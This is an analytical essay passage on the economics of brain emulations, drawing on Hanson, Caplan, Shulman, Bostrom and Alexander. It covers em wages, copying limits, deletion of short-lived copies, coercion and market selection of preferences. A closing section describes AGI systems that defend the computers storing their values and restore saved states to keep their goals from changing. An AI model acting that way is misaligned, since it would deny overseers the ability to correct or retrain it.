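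A government couldn't afford to guarantee an income to every copy, but it could promise a fixed sum to each original person, for all of that person's copies to divide. Each new copy would then reduce its own family's shares rather than add to public spending. A family that copied freely would still become poor.

### Would limits on copying hold?

Hanson's result needs competition among the suppliers of labour, but even a monopoly would push human wages most of the way down. If a single family of copies controlled all em labour and set its price to maximise profit, it would charge $2 an hour in the square-root economy with hardware costing $1 an hour. Renting out 225 million ems at a profit of $1 each brings in far more than renting out a million at a profit of $29 each. With the labour exponent from Hanson's growth model, the family would charge $4. A family that controlled only one profession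 might charge more, but high prices would tempt other ems to train for it.

A legal limit on copying could keep wages high if governments enforced it, but Hanson thinks the reward for cheating would be too great. In Overcoming Bias' *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* he imagines ems that cost $10 a year to run but earn $100, and warns that people would steal copies and force them to work on hidden computers. To stop this, officials might have to keep inspecting every object that could contain a computer.

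But enforcement would not have to be perfect to keep wages above subsistence, as long as it kept illegal copying small. If the law kept the workforce at one million and criminals secretly added 100,000 copies, the wage in the square-root economy would fall from $30 to about $28.60. Halving it would take three million hidden copies, which would be hard to hide because they would use a lot of electricity and need buyers for their work. Hanson's point that a few willing ems are enough to bring wages down to subsistence applies when each may copy itself without limit.

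Countries that refuse the limit are a bigger problem. Hanson told io9 that the em economy would blossom in the few places with friendly rules, and that these "would soon dominate the world". Even a single country could do this. If it started with 1% of world output, allowed free copying and doubled its output every month while the rest of the world barely grew, it would overtake everyone else combined in about seven months. With the growth rates from Hanson's earlier model, 45% a year against 4.3%, it would need about 11 years. The dispute over bottlenecks therefore matters a great deal, because 11 years would give other governments time to negotiate or retaliate.

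A small country would also have to buy chips from abroad and sell its ems' work there. If other countries refused to trade with it, as members of the Montreal Protocol refused to trade CFCs with non-members, it would grow much more slowly. A country that held out would be far harder to contain if it could make its own chips and had a large home market.

Hanson prefers taxing copies to banning them. In the square-root economy, a tax of $1 an hour per em would raise the cost of labour to $2 and leave 225 million ems at work. It would bring in $225 million an hour, or $225 for each of the original million people, who used to earn $30. Output would be half what it would be without the tax, but still 15 times its old level. Evading the tax would save an employer only $1 an hour, while evading a ban that kept wages at $30 would save $29, so the tax should be easier to enforce. As Hanson himself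 noticed, the policy is awkward because it takes money from very poor ems and gives it to people who are rich by comparison.

### How close is brain emulation?

No existing model contains everything an emulation probably needs. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which may produce the right outputs through the wrong internal processes. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

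Mapping has advanced the furthest. A connectome maps all the neurons in a nervous system and their connections. Researchers have completed connectomes for a tiny worm and for adult fruit flies. In September 2026 they published one of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons (Live Science, *New map of a male fly central nervous system*). The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

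A mouse has about 70 million neurons. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that mapping them could take 17 years and cost $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading alone. Maximilian Schons's Asimov Press essay *Building Brains on a Computer* lowers this to about $100 million and five years. The savings come from AI that checks the maps, a gel that enlarges brain tissue so ordinary light microscopes can image it, and coloured labels that help tell neurons apart.

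At the same price per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost about $120 billion, though this is only a rough extrapolation. Copying matters so much to the economics because it spreads this cost over many minds. With a billion copies, the cost would be $120 each.

A map alone doesn't show how each neuron behaves. Researchers also need recordings from living brains, and no one has yet captured every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Models also leave out most of the chemistry that adjusts how neurons respond. In 2024 a group at Berkeley used the fly connectome to reproduce some of the activity behind feeding and grooming. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. The model can't form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026).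 An em working as a lawyer would need to remember its clients to be of much use.

Larger simulations rely on more guesswork. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics chips. They had to infer the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and gave each neuron far fewer connections than a real one has. The model ran at 1/120 of the speed of a real brain.

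Running it at full speed would take about 1.7 million such chips. If each rented for $2 an hour, the hardware would cost about $3.4 million an hour, over 100,000 times the $30 wage. If prices halved every two years, as in Hanson's model, the gap would close in about 34 years. The true figure could be much higher, because a working emulation would need more detail, or lower, because better software could do the same work with fewer chips. Schons similarly thinks the first human emulation is plausible within the next few decades.

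A Stanford project plans to train a digital twin of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful.

### AI workers that are not emulations

Hanson expected ems to arrive before human-level AI. He told io9 that, at the pace of the previous twenty years, AI would need two to four centuries to match people in most areas. AI has since advanced much faster, so copyable workers now seem more likely to be AI models than scanned brains.

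In his 2012 talk, Hanson predicted that any machine worker that can be copied in a factory and substitute for people would bring falling wages, a population explosion and rising returns to ownership. His predictions about the workers' personalities, friendships and loyalties to their copies apply only to emulations, because they depend on the workers having human minds.

The wage rule also applies to AI models, with small changes. Here w is the price a customer pays for an hour of a model's work, T is the cost of training the model and N is the number of copies that run. Even the few willing volunteers are unnecessary, because no copy has to agree that its life would be worth living. A company with the best model can charge well above its running costs until a rival catches up, and it would not spend billions on training unless it expected to earn more than those running costs. But once a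 developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, anyone with the hardware can run copies, and competition pushes the price towards h.

Ems and AI would affect human workers at different speeds. An em with good enough senses and a suitable body could do almost any job its original could, while AI takes over jobs unevenly. One version of the model in Hanson's growth paper covers this uneven case by ranking jobs from those where computers have the biggest advantage to those where people do. In this version, while computers do only a few jobs, they make the remaining human work more valuable and wages rise. As computers take over more jobs, wages can eventually fall along with the price of computers.

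The shift from rising to falling wages could come quickly. In one of Hanson's examples, jobs are ranked by people's advantage over computers, and that advantage is three times as large three-quarters of the way up the ranking as it is a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, machines go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in four years. Human wages could keep rising only if people's advantage in the remaining jobs grew fast enough to offset the falling price of machines, so rising wages in the early years are poor evidence that wages will keep rising.

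## What kinds of minds would an emulation economy keep, and would their lives be good?

When wages are near subsistence, a mind that is slightly worse at its job than another may not earn enough to cover its hardware. Suppose hardware rents for $1 an hour. An em lawyer who does $1.05 worth of work an hour can cover that rent, but one who does 95 cents' worth can't. An employer of humans may still hire the weaker lawyer because the better one is busy, but an employer of ems can make another copy of the better one. Copies of a few people could therefore make up most of the workforce.

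Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages. Their members would be about as exceptional as today's Olympic gold medallists and heads of state. The figure of 1,000 is a guess, since it depends on how many different talents the economy needs. But the selection could be severe, since 1,000 people out of 8 billion is one in eight million.

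With selection that severe, even weak links between personality and productivity would strongly affect which personalities are chosen. Suppose productivity follows a bell curve, employers pick the 1,000 most productive people in the world, and some trait has a correlation of only 0.2 with productivity. Those people would average about one standard deviation above the population mean in that trait, which is higher than roughly 85% of the population. Hanson uses such links to predict that ems would tend to be married, religious, conscientious, agreeable and early risers. However, a link that holds among ordinary workers may not hold at the extremes.

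### Work, deletion and retirement

Hanson expects ems to work perhaps 12 hours a day, measured in the time they experience. "Spurs" would do most of this work. These are copies that an em makes at the start of a working day and that end or retire when the day is over. An em that works for 12 hours and rests for 12 needs hardware for all 24, but a spur needs it only while it works. Hanson estimates the saving at a factor of two or three. However, the original learns nothing from what its spurs do.

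Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, a mostly admiring response to *The Age of Em*, describes how far employers could take this. They could save a surgeon's mind after a good night's sleep and load the rested copy whenever the current one tired. Or an em could spend every day on holiday and make a thousand copies of itself each morning. The copies would work for 24 hours, and then the employer would delete them. Each copy would remember a life of constant holidays, although 99.9% of the ems would be at work.

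Hanson thinks ems would regard the end of a spur as something they chose not to remember, rather than as a death. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of his book, doubts this because each spur would be a fully aware mind with its own identity. Selection gives Hanson a partial answer, since people who hated the idea would refuse to make spurs and lose work to people who didn't mind. This explains why few spurs would resist, but it doesn't show whether ending them harms them.

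Hanson expects even ems that escape deletion to become less flexible with experience, so that after a few centuries of subjective time they could no longer compete with younger ones. An em could then retire cheaply by running more slowly, since hardware costs are roughly proportional to speed. In Alexander's example, running at normal speed costs $100 a year. An em with $10 invested at 1% earns 10 cents a year, enough to run at a thousandth of normal speed indefinitely.

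That em would experience one week every twenty years. Since the em era might be over in a year or two, the em's retirement might feel shorter than a day. But a 1% return is too low for an economy that doubles every month. If the $10 grew as fast as the economy and hardware prices stayed the same, it could pay for more than four-fifths of normal speed. The main threat to retired ems would be war or upheaval, which could destroy their savings or hardware.

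Some of this picture follows from Hanson's premises, whatever personalities ems have. If copying is cheap, competition is strong and hardware costs rise with speed, then employers will favour a few originals and use short-lived copies of anyone who consents, and retirement at slow speeds will be a cheap option.

Hanson infers the 12-hour days, marriages and religious habits by analogy with people today. He justifies the analogy by assuming that nobody will understand brains well enough to change them much, so ems will remain psychologically human. In a reply to Caplan on Overcoming Bias, he points out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. Working 12 hours a day, six days a week, comes to 72 hours, and we readily recognise those men as human.

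### Would employers choose docile minds?

Caplan agrees that employers would copy very few people but expects them to choose different ones. He asks why ems would not mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. Caplan says the whole analysis depends on which people get emulated, in a passage Hanson quotes in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged them 80% wrong. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson counted 63% wrong from the same judgments and traced half of those to the assumption that ems would be like robots.

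Caplan (2016) argues that most people would feel little sympathy for ems, so the law would not protect them. Whoever ran the first ems could decide which minds to copy and how to treat them, and could choose slavery. In his view, a slave-owner's only selfish reason to be lenient is uncertainty about what each slave can do. An owner who punished everyone below the 90th percentile of output would punish nine-tenths of the workforce, many for missing a target they could never have met.

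Copying would remove this uncertainty. An owner could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, record what they achieved, and hold every later copy to the same standard. Caplan (2016) adds that docile ems would be even more profitable, because their owners would not have to spend anything on frightening them.

Hanson replies that threats of pain seem to work only for routine, physical labour. He says the best comparison for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and he doubts that anyone thinks torture would improve their work. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, he adds that extreme docility would be worth having only if rebellion were frequent and expensive. In that case, slave-owners would face either rebellion or workers with no initiative, while employers of free ems would face neither.

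In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson also cites personality research that associates docility with agreeableness but more strongly with neuroticism. Agreeable people tend to be more productive and neurotic people less productive, which gives no clear reason to select for docility. He expects the first ems to be highly paid volunteers in a world that forbids slavery. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, an owner gains almost nothing by taking an em's wages.

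That last point is weaker than it looks. An owner who used fear to get 10% more work from the same hardware would gain much more than the em's tiny surplus, and in a very competitive market a 10% advantage could determine which owners survived. The dispute therefore depends on whether coercion raises output in complex jobs, and neither side has much evidence.

Caplan relies on the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb quickly while fearing execution. But Soviet spies had given them much of the American design. Hanson's history has problems too. *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Hansen, 2016) objects that some of Hanson's statements about slavery are wrong. For example, Hanson puts slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South, but the 1860 census counted about a third of the people in the slave states as enslaved.

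Slave-owners would also have difficulty supervising ems. Peter McCluskey, a reader commenting on Caplan's argument, pointed out that a human who checked on fast ems once a day would see them about once every three or four years of the ems' time. Owners could appoint ems as overseers, but overseers need judgment and initiative. But Hanson expects many spur tasks to take about an hour, and short tasks are often easy to check. Docile minds might therefore do much of the routine work even if more independent ones ran the companies.

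### Minds that would die for their copies

Ems might also be willing to sacrifice themselves without a master forcing them. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes "superorganisms", groups of related ems whose members are ready to die for the group's shared aims. Shulman thinks these groups would have large advantages over ems that care mainly about themselves.

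One advantage is that the group could save an em at its most alert, run a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output several times on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. It could test changes to the emulation software in the same way, even though most changes would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. Self-concerned ems would object to being used in either of these last two ways.

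In a competitive market, even a modest productivity advantage could determine which ems survive. If a self-concerned em produces $1 of work an hour and a member of a superorganism produces $1.20 on the same hardware, the superorganism can bid the hardware's rent up to nearly $1.20 an hour. Self-concerned ems that live on their wages then can't afford the hardware they need to exist.

Some people alive today may already have attitudes that would let them accept deletion as ems. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, over a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, and slightly fewer towards the view that the person dies. Others might accept deletion out of loyalty to their other copies, much as a soldier accepts death in battle. An em that cared equally about all its future copies would also want them to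 care about one another, so it would have a reason to strengthen this loyalty.

Shulman's most disturbing example is a war in which whoever strikes first destroys the other side but loses 90% of its own population in retaliation. Individuals who cared about their own survival would each face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism might see the loss as little worse than its daily deletions. If its population doubled every month, it would recover in just over three months.

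The same loyalty could make peace easier to enforce. Rival superorganisms could send joint teams of inspectors into each other's territory and restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state afterwards, so they would bring no secrets home. Shulman thinks superorganisms might form a singleton this way, which could be good or terrible depending on their values.

Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, replies that sharing values has greater drawbacks than Shulman assumes. Copies in different jobs develop different skills, which may be hard to merge into one mind. A group that keeps restoring one all-purpose em would therefore lose to specialists in each job. Hanson also thinks contracts could provide most of the same benefits. An em could agree before copying itself that each copy would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He notes that successful organisations share values closely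 within a team or firm but much less across a nation.

The disagreement is mainly about scale. Hanson's spurs already accept deletion, and that willingness is enough for them to outbid ems that refuse it. But the war example requires whole populations to be loyal to a common cause, and Hanson's objections apply mostly to loyalty on that scale.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

Superorganisms would still consist of whole human minds, but Bostrom asks what would happen if whole minds stopped being the cheapest way to get work done. In his outsourcing scenario, researchers learn to separate an upload's mental abilities into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work with more partners and earn more, so standards spread. Uploads then outsource one ability after another, eventually including decisions about their own lives. Those who prefer to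 think for themselves gradually lose ground to more efficient rivals.

Whether this happens depends partly on the cost of dealing with outsiders. Suppose a mind can do a calculation itself for 5 cents, while a module charges 1 cent. If explaining the problem to the module costs another 6 cents, the mind does the work itself. Once a common standard cuts that cost to 2 cents, outsourcing is cheaper. Bostrom accepts that the most efficient bundle of abilities might be roughly a human mind. But he sees no strong reason to expect it, since human minds developed under limits that software doesn't have, such as being unable to copy part of one brain into another.

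The resulting world could contain structures much more intricate than a brain and still have no conscious beings in it. Bostrom compares these structures to corporations, which are complex but, most people assume, feel nothing beyond what their members feel. The loss would be the lack of consciousness, since he has no objection to minds running on silicon.

In his other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds stay conscious but lose nearly everything that makes consciousness worth having. Humor, love, games, art and friendship helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they might not help uploads do the same. The fittest workers might do nothing but repetitive, intense labour to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

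Alexander expects ems to move in this direction quickly. Employers could give one part of an em's brain the equivalent of a stimulant, without bodily side effects, and reload a saved copy if anything went wrong. They could also control the reward centre, the part of the brain that produces pleasure, so that the em only ever wanted to do its assigned task. He imagines the process ending in an "Ascended Economy", an idea he takes from Nick Land, in which automated companies make batteries for the trucks of other automated companies and no person wants any of it.

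In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that these features of human minds are more useful than Alexander thinks. Breaks make workers more productive, letting their minds wander helps them notice hidden problems, and love and sex can help people form and keep the relationships that work depends on. Hanson expects ems to lose some of their interest in art, sex or parenting, but not to lose whole mental abilities. He limits this claim to the early em era and offers no assurance about later periods.

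### Would art and play survive as signals?

People do many things with no obvious practical use, such as dancing and writing poetry. One evolutionary explanation is that these are costly signals, which show others qualities that are hard to observe directly and hard to fake. A peacock's huge tail is the standard example, because only a healthy bird can carry one. If ems also needed to prove their abilities, art and play might survive for the same reason.

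Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. First, many displays in nature serve to attract mates, but uploads could reproduce by copying. Second, inspectors might be able to examine a mind directly and certify its qualities, much as lenders today rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches. Third, a costly signal need not be valuable in itself. Kwakiutl chiefs in the Pacific Northwest, for example, competed by destroying large amounts of their own wealth.

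Copying strengthens his case, because once one em has proved its talent, the same evidence applies to a million copies, and most of them have little left to prove. Hanson similarly expects ems to show off less than we do, because they would be poorer and would already know one another's clans well. But he expects clans to pay some of their young members to do impressive things that the others could boast about. That would keep some art alive, though most ems would not make any themselves.

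### Are such lives worth living?

Hanson argues that em poverty would be much milder than human poverty. Ems would live in beautiful virtual homes and would not need to suffer hunger, illness or dirt. Most jobs would be at least somewhat challenging, and being poor would carry little shame because nearly everyone would be poor. He adds that productive people tend to be happier. This world would therefore rank highly under an ethical theory that counts lives worth living, since there might be trillions of them.

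He also points out that nearly all humans before the last few centuries lived near subsistence. Caplan replies that this would hardly comfort a parent whose child was going to be that poor. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports that people who live in poverty do not romanticize it as some outsiders do. But human poverty often involves hunger and disease, so these surveys are weak evidence about lives that mainly lack free time.

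If ems are conscious, Caplan expects their lives to be "hard, if not hellish", because owners would threaten them with the pains that Hanson says they could avoid. He still hopes the em era will come, because he doubts that a simulation would be conscious. If ems aren't conscious, humans would become rich and nobody would suffer. But the question is unsettled. If there is a 10% chance that he is wrong, and a trillion ems would then lead such lives, the expected number of hard or hellish lives is 100 billion, not far below the number of humans who have ever lived.

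Alexander admits that a utilitarian, who judges a world by the happiness in it, would struggle to object to ems who love working 18 hours a day. He objects anyway, because he thinks people value other things besides contentment and security. Hanson replies that Alexander has a full-time job as a psychiatrist and also writes long essays, so he is the sort of workaholic people admire. This is a good defence of lives devoted to work, but it does little to justify an employer controlling what a mind can enjoy.

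These verdicts differ largely because their authors disagree about which mental features help a mind to work.

| What helps a mind compete | What ems would be like | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness and enjoyment | Busy and mostly content | Hanson |
| Consciousness but not enjoyment | Aware, with little pleasure or much fear | Bostrom's all-work scenario; Caplan, if ems are conscious |
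| Neither | Productive, with no experience at all | Bostrom's outsourcing scenario; Alexander's Ascended Economy |

Alexander considers the last outcome morally neutral in itself and thinks humans might live comfortably alongside it on their investments. Bostrom calls it a catastrophe, because conscious beings could have used the same resources.

Consciousness might also survive without being useful. Selection removes a useless feature only if minds that lack it are cheaper or better. Hanson, replying to a reader of Caplan's review, said that nobody knows of a "self-awareness" part that engineers could cut out of a brain while leaving the rest working. If whole-brain emulations are conscious, this would protect consciousness as long as employers kept copying whole brains, but not if they switched to modules.

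An em's enjoyment has to raise its output enough to make up for the working time it takes. If leisure fills 10% of an em's time, output in the remaining 90% must rise by about 11%. Rest could easily achieve this for an ordinary worker. Hanson cites research, which Alexander quotes, showing that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and that rest restores about 1% a minute. At those rates, an em that worked for 12 hours without a break would lose about 36% of its output on average, while short breaks to recover would take up only about a tenth of its day.

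A rested spur that worked for one hour and then ended would lose only about 3% of its output to fatigue, so its employer would have no reason to give it a break. If a thousand such spurs shared the memory of one em's holiday, the holiday would be worthwhile if it raised their output by about 0.1%. Enjoyment could then easily survive selection because it helped ems work, but for every em on holiday, a thousand spurs would be working with the memory of that holiday and would end without another rest.

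## Which preferences win when economic selection runs for a long time?

An employer who copies the best em lawyer selects on purpose, but markets also select among firms and investors without anyone intending it. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has filling stations, so an economist who knows which one can predict where the traffic will soon be. If the stations move to another road, the traffic moves there too, even though no traveller changes course.

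Firms that make profits survive, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. They only have to do better than their actual rivals. Alchian also warned that luck can look like skill. He used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss a coin every second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are level again. After ten years, roughly a hundred pairs would still be playing. If players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. The age of a firm or fortune is therefore poor evidence that its owners had the right habits.

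Milton Friedman argued more confidently in 1953 that businesses that happen to act like well-informed profit-maximisers prosper and expand, while others shrink unless outsiders keep adding money. If so, economists could assume that firms maximise profit without believing that managers calculate how to do it.

*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews the objections. Selection can only act on behaviour that somebody already practises, and it may not favour profit-maximisers at all. In a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, owners decide how much of a firm's earnings to reinvest and how much to pay themselves. A firm that maximises the expected value of these payouts keeps only a limited reserve, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. Firms that hold more back have a chance of lasting indefinitely. Over long periods, selection may therefore favour keeping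 wealth over consuming it.

### Why the highest average return can lose

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and bets on it pay even money. Someone who stakes half their wealth on heads every year gains 10% a year on average, while someone who stakes a fifth gains only 4%. But in a typical century, with 60 heads and 40 tails, the first person ends with about 3% of their original fortune and the second with 7.5 times theirs. The first person's average is higher because of a few extremely lucky runs.

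Gains and losses multiply, so the long-run result depends on the expected logarithm of growth. For a stake of one fifth, this is 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about 0.020 a year. For a stake of one half, it is about −0.034. In 1956 the engineer John Kelly worked out how to find the stake that maximizes this number, which for this coin is one fifth.

Blume and Easley proved in 1992 that a similar result holds in markets, where the odds depend on prices, which change as wealth changes hands. Sandroni summarises the result in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000). If all investors save at the same rate, those who maximise the expected logarithm of next period's outcomes eventually hold all the wealth. If nobody follows that rule, the investors with the most accurate predictions need not win.

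*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) gives a simple model of how this happens. Suppose each year has a 60% chance of being wet, and investors can buy claims that pay $1 after a wet year or $1 after a dry one. Clara knows the true chance, but Daniel thinks it is 50%. They start with equal wealth, save the same share of it, and split their savings between the two claims in proportion to the chances they give wet and dry years. Ignoring interest, a claim on a wet year then costs 55 cents.

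Each wet year multiplies the ratio of Clara's wealth to Daniel's by 60/50, and each dry year multiplies it by 40/50. After a typical century, she is 7.5 times as rich as he is, and the price of the claim has moved to 59 cents, which is more accurate even though neither of them has learned anything.

### When patience beats accuracy

Later work allows for people saving at different rates. An investor's discount factor, β, is the weight they give to enjoyment next year compared with the same enjoyment now. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that under certain conditions only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives. These conditions include complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event, and total resources that do not grow without limit.

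In the simplest version, each investor has a survival index

s = ln β − I

where I measures how wrong their beliefs are. To calculate it, we multiply the true probability of each event by the logarithm of the true probability divided by the believed one, then add up the results. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing. Attitudes to risk make no difference.

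Daniel's error about the weather lowers his index by about 0.020. If Clara's discount factor is 0.95 and his is 0.98, her index is −0.051 and his is −0.040. Daniel wins despite his mistake because Clara spends 5% of her wealth each year and he spends only 2%. After a typical 400 years, he is about 80 times as rich as she is, and the market price is close to his mistaken 50 cents.

The index doesn't depend on why someone is patient, so a miser, a family building a dynasty and a charity waiting for a better time to give would all have the same advantage.

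In a growing economy, selection also depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption as they get richer. Someone who expects to be rich later, and to care little about having more by then, has a reason to spend now. Blume and Easley's 2008 survey adds a term δg to the index, where g is the growth rate and δ is higher for people whose interest fades more slowly. With growth of 2% a year, raising δ from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.01 to the index, about as much as raising β from 0.95 to 0.96. A higher δ is therefore an advantage when the economy grows and a disadvantage when it shrinks.

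Incomplete markets can even reward mistakes. In another of Blume and Easley's examples, only one asset is available to two investors. One correctly expects it to double their money each period, while the other expects it to triple. The optimist saves more as a result, and the accurate investor has no way to bet against that forecast. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate investor holds less than 2% of their combined wealth after ten periods.

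Simulations also give mixed results. According to *A Numerical Study on the Evolution of Portfolio Rules*, investors who maximise expected log growth can save somewhat less than certain rivals and still dominate the market. But LeBaron (2007) found that selection led to good forecasts only when investors had logarithmic preferences, and concluded that selection for rational investors is "far from generic". The case that selection favours patience is stronger than the case that it favours rationality, because a fortune always grows faster when its owner saves more of the same return.

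### Two fortunes over a thousand years

Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 5% a year, compounded continuously. One spends a tenth of this income and the other a hundredth, so their fortunes grow at 4.5% and 4.95% a year.

| Years | Larger fortune divided by smaller | Thriftier family's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 51% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 500 | 9.5 | 90% |
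| 1,000 | 90 | 99% |

A difference in thrift that hardly anyone would notice in a lifetime largely determines who is rich after a thousand years. The thriftier family takes 154 years to become twice as rich as the other. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) found that investors with mistaken beliefs are eventually eliminated if everyone has the same preferences, but that with realistic numbers the process is "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, a persistently wrong investor can come to dominate.

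The thousand-year figure also assumes a return that could not last. At 4.5%, one dollar would grow over that time to about 300,000 times the world's present annual output. If the return fell to 1% and the families kept spending the same shares of their income, the gap between their growth rates would shrink from 0.45 to 0.09 percentage points. The 90-fold difference would then take 5,000 years to appear.

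### What slows selection down

For thrift to take over in this way, people must keep differing in how thrifty they are, and heirs must inherit the habit along with the money. The environment must also keep favoring thrift, and these conditions must last long enough for small differences to add up.

Inheritance is the least reliable of these conditions. Over a 30-year generation, the thriftier family's wealth grows by about 14% relative to the other's. Dividing the estate among thrifty heirs does not undo this gain, because together they still hold all the money, but some heirs will be spendthrifts. If thrift starts out rare, it can spread only if thrifty heirs receive more than about 87% of the family's wealth in each generation, ignoring spendthrifts whose children turn out thrifty.

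The effect of a tax depends on its design. A tax that takes the same share of both fortunes leaves their ratio unchanged. A 30% tax on investment income narrows the gap in growth rates and delays the 90-fold difference by about 430 years. An annual wealth tax of 0.5% on the larger fortune alone would more than cancel its growth advantage.

A trust could guard against spendthrift heirs, because its founder can write the saving rule into its terms. In *Dreamtime Finance*, Hanson predicts that funds which reinvest nearly all their gains will eventually dominate financial markets unless the world coordinates to block them. These funds would follow a version of Kelly's rule. If they expected land to make up 30% of the world's wealth in the distant future, they would put 30% of their money into land, whatever its current price. Many such arrangements are now legally unenforceable, but Hanson doubts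 that this barrier would last in a large, decentralised world.

He would welcome such funds, partly because so much saving would lower interest rates and give people more reason to care about the distant future. Preventing $1 million of damage 200 years from now is worth about $45 today at an interest rate of 5%, but about $135,000 at 1%. In this case, selection would strengthen concern for the distant future, which many people value. However, a fund that wins by hardly ever spending does little good until it starts to spend.

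Changing technology weakens selection by changing which habits make a family richer. Suppose chance decided every 50 years which of the two families had the advantage. After 1,000 years, one would typically be two or three times as rich as the other, rather than 90 times as rich. Andrew Lo, who proposed the adaptive markets hypothesis, similarly told Nautilus that markets become efficient only if the environment is stable and selection has a long time to work.

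Blume and Easley explain that selection can also change which kind of firm is more profitable, because prices shift as successful firms grow. In some models of this process, inefficient firms drive out efficient ones and the market never stabilizes.

### Is the present an exception?

If Hanson is right that we live in a "dreamtime", wealth and rapid change have suspended selection only temporarily. He expects our distant descendants to live close to subsistence in a slowly changing world, as our distant ancestors did. Assadi compares the effect of rapid change to the saying that generals always fight the last war, which is a fair criticism only if each war is very different from the last.

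The claim that rapid growth must end is hard to dispute. If income per person grew by 2% a year for 1,000 years, it would be about 400 million times as high as today. But people would become poor again only if population kept rising, so the prediction of renewed poverty depends on fertility.

Selection on preferences should be easiest to see in fertility, because people who want large families produce more people who may want the same. More than half of all countries now have fewer than the roughly 2.1 children per woman needed to keep a population stable. Hanson considers this far below what selection would favour and points to the growth of groups like the Hutterites. The Amish have also grown, from roughly 5,000 people in North America in 1900 to more than 400,000 now, because they have large families and most of their children stay Amish. If they kept doubling every 20 years, they would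 outnumber the present population of the United States in about two centuries.

Selection could also raise fertility outside such groups. Studies in rich countries usually find that people from large families have slightly larger families, with a correlation of about 0.1 to 0.2. Suppose women have 1.5 children on average, with a variance of 1.5. Large families contribute more children, so the average child grows up in a family with 2.5 children, one more than the average woman has. If 15% of that difference carries over, the next generation will have 1.65 children on average. At that pace, fertility would return to 2.1 in four generations, or about 120 years.

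But culture can change much faster than that. Women in Quebec had about four children each in the late 1950s and fewer than two by the early 1970s. At 0.15 children per generation, selection would need more than 13 generations to reverse such a fall. Hutterite families have also become smaller since the mid-twentieth century. Hanson now places more weight on cultural drift, in which a society's norms change without selection to keep them useful.

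The Amish may be growing as much because they keep outside influences away as because they want children. If so, selection would favour insular groups, whatever else they valued. The Amish also rely on customers and hospitals outside the community, so their way of life might not work for 400 million people as it does for 400,000. The evidence gives good reason to doubt that low fertility will last forever, but little reason to think that population will grow until incomes fall back to subsistence.

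### Could values stop depending on competition?

Values might become fixed before selection has had much time to change them. Assadi describes how this could happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do almost all human labour more cheaply or effectively than people. Human societies change their values partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, but AGI systems need not age. They could protect a detailed record of their values with digital error correction, defend the computers that held it, and restore an earlier saved state if their goals drifted. If a group of people had chosen those goals, Assadi would count this as humanity choosing its future, even if most people had no say.

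Assadi adds that ending human ageing could slow changes in values, because leaders could stay in power indefinitely. Some institutions have already lasted a long time without being obviously the most competitive. He quotes John Adams, who predicted in 1787 that America's new institutions would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years", though they have lasted less than 240 years so far.

Competition can still select among values that never change. If a thousand rival AGI systems each kept different goals forever and some grew faster than others, selection would work better than it does among people, because goals would be inherited perfectly. Which values win would stop depending on competition only if one power controlled all the others, or if agents competed equally well whatever they ultimately wanted.

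Agents with different values can compete equally well if they can put off what they want. An agent that hopes to fill a galaxy with music could save and build for a million years just as single-mindedly as one that wants only to expand, and begin the music afterwards. In terms of the survival index, it could be just as patient and have equally accurate beliefs. Delay doesn't help agents whose values require using resources continuously. An agent that wants its workers to have free time every day has to give up the work they would have done in that time.

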